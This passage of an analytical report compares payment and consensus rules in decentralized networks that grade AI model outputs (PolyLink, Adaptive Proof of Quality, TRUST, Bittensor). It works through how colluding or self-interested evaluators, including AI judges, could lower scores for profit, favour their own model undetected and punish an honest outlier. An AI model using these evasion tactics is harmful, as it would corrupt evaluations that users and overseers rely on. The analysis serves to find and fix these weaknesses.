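PolyLink's payment formula also gives validators a reason to give everyone lower scores. Any pay that a worker (the operator of a computer running a model) loses through a low score goes to the validators. With Liu and colleagues' settings, a score of 0.8 gives the worker 56 percent of the pay and the validators 44 percent. A score of 0.6 gives the worker 42 percent and the validators 58 percent, almost a third more. If the whole committee lowers its scores together, the median falls too and nobody loses stake.

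Liu and colleagues tested whether PolyLink's judges could detect bad answers, but not whether validators could collude. An AI judge flagged 49 of 50 bad answers and wrongly flagged 6 of 50 good ones. A smaller, cheaper model flagged 33 of the bad answers and one of the good ones.

### Proof of Quality: less influence for evaluators who diverge

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, propose reducing an evaluator's influence instead of taking its stake. A few randomly chosen evaluators score each answer from 0 to 10. After each job, the network multiplies each one's trust weight by

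1 + λ × (0.5 − d)

where λ sets the speed of adjustment and d is the distance from the consensus divided by 10. Trust therefore falls only when a score is more than five points from the consensus.

An evaluator that is always four points too generous still gains trust. If λ is 0.1, its weight grows by 1 percent per job, while the weight of an evaluator half a point from the consensus grows by 4.5 percent. The rule also caps each evaluator's weight. If the cap is twice the starting weight, the more accurate evaluator reaches it after 16 jobs and the generous one after 70. From then on they have equal influence, although the generous one still earns less because pay also depends on closeness to the consensus.

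Tian and colleagues simulated four attacks using real scores from question-answering and summarization tasks. Dishonest evaluators added random noise, raised their scores, lowered them, or made occasional large changes. Robust methods of combining scores, such as the median or an average that leaves out extreme scores, stayed closer to a separate measure of quality than a simple average did. None of the attacks, as defined, targets one model's answers, so the tests do not cover an evaluator that scores every model honestly except its own.

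The simulations also show why divergence is weak evidence of dishonesty. The evaluators' reliability varied widely even without an attack, and on some tasks an evaluator could tend to score better answers lower.

### TRUST: hiding whose work it is

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a network that checks the reasoning of AI models step by step. The network divides the reasoning into short segments and sends them to computer programs, AI models or human experts. It mixes segments from several companies so that auditors cannot tell whose work they are checking. A longer paper with the same short title (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds uses such as ranking models and labeling data. The network draws auditors at random in proportion to stake, seals their votes and can take stake from those who vote incorrectly.

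Hiding the source should help against judges who are biased towards a familiar name. It is less useful against an owner, who can record everything its model writes and search that record for the segment. In Bittensor, blinding would also require an intermediary between validators and miners, and validators would have to trust it not to reveal who wrote what. Dividing the work into short segments may also cause auditors to miss errors that span several of them, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

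Huang and colleagues measured the network's accuracy at 72.4 percent, which they report is 4 to 18 percent above other methods. They also report that the network stayed resilient with 20 percent corruption. That is below the one-third limit their guarantees assume, so the result does not show what a dishonest majority could do.

In their 2026 paper, Huang and colleagues also argue that dishonest auditors would lose money. In their example, a human auditor earns 6 for a correct vote and has a 20 to 50 percent chance of losing 8 for an incorrect one. The chance is higher for auditors with a poor record. Honest auditors make mistakes 30 percent of the time but still earn at least 3 per segment on average. The paper puts the chance that a dishonest auditor breaks even over a day at less than 1 in 10²⁷.

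But that auditor votes falsely on every segment and always ends up in the minority. An auditor that lies only about its own model would keep a normal record. By the same formulas, each false vote would lose it about 5.8, so a private gain of 6 would make the lie profitable.

Human panels would also be less reliable than the paper suggests. When a tenth of auditors are dishonest, the paper gives an 84.7 percent chance that at least four of five human auditors vote correctly, but its own formula gives 39 percent.

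### When the honest evaluator is the outlier

Suppose five evaluators with equal stakes grade a poor answer. Four give it 8 out of 10, and the fifth correctly gives it 2. In TRUST, where auditors vote to pass or fail, four pass it and one fails it. With the median as the consensus, the designs treat the evaluator that was right as follows:

| Design | Result for the evaluator that was right |
|---|---|
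| PolyLink | Loses part of its stake if the gap exceeds the threshold |
| Adaptive Proof of Quality | Loses 60% of its pay for agreement, and a little influence |
| TRUST | Earns nothing and has a 20–50% chance of losing stake |

The false score becomes the consensus and the other four earn their full reward for agreeing, whether they colluded or made the same honest mistake. PolyLink and TRUST can punish an outlier more harshly than Yuma Consensus, which reduces the outlier's income but not its stake.

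A test item with a known answer would reverse this outcome, because the four would fail it and the fifth would pass. TRUST includes such items, but its calculation of auditors' profits leaves them out and counts a vote as correct if it agrees with the consensus. A network could also send large disagreements to an outside grader before taking anyone's stake. That would protect an honest outlier, but it would not help if every evaluator gave the same false score.

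### Can anonymous evaluators step aside?

Judges and auditors commonly disclose conflicts of interest and step aside from cases in which they have a stake. None of the three designs appears to include such a rule. An anonymous evaluator can hide a conflict because nobody can check whether it has one.

Bittensor's present formulas would make it hard for even an honest owner to avoid grading its own miner. Suppose C does not grade its miner and gives X all of its weight. A still scores the miners 0.9 and 0.1, and B still scores them 0.8 and 0.2.

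| | C scores what it believes (0.85 / 0.15) | C leaves Y out (1 / 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Y's share of miners' pay | 13.5% | 7.4% |
| C's share of dividends | 31.1% | 28.7% |
| C's share of both pools | 22.3% | 18.1% |

The chain treats C's silence as a score of zero, so Y loses almost half its pay and C loses about a fifth of its income. A fair recusal rule would leave C's stake out of the calculation of Y's score. The remaining validators would then have more influence over that score, which could be a problem in a subnet where two or three of them hold most of the stake.

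Disclosure is more practical for companies that operate under their own names. Yuma has publicly said that it funds subnet operators, so a rule could require it to list those operators and abstain from votes that affect them. A false statement could then damage its reputation or break a contract with its investors.

When owners are anonymous, the audit condition applies to discovering the hidden link between an evaluator and those it grades. C's quiet favoritism was worth about 99 alpha a day. If outsiders took a year on average to discover who owned Y, the penalty would have to be about 36,000 alpha to offset the gain, and C might withdraw its stake before they found out.
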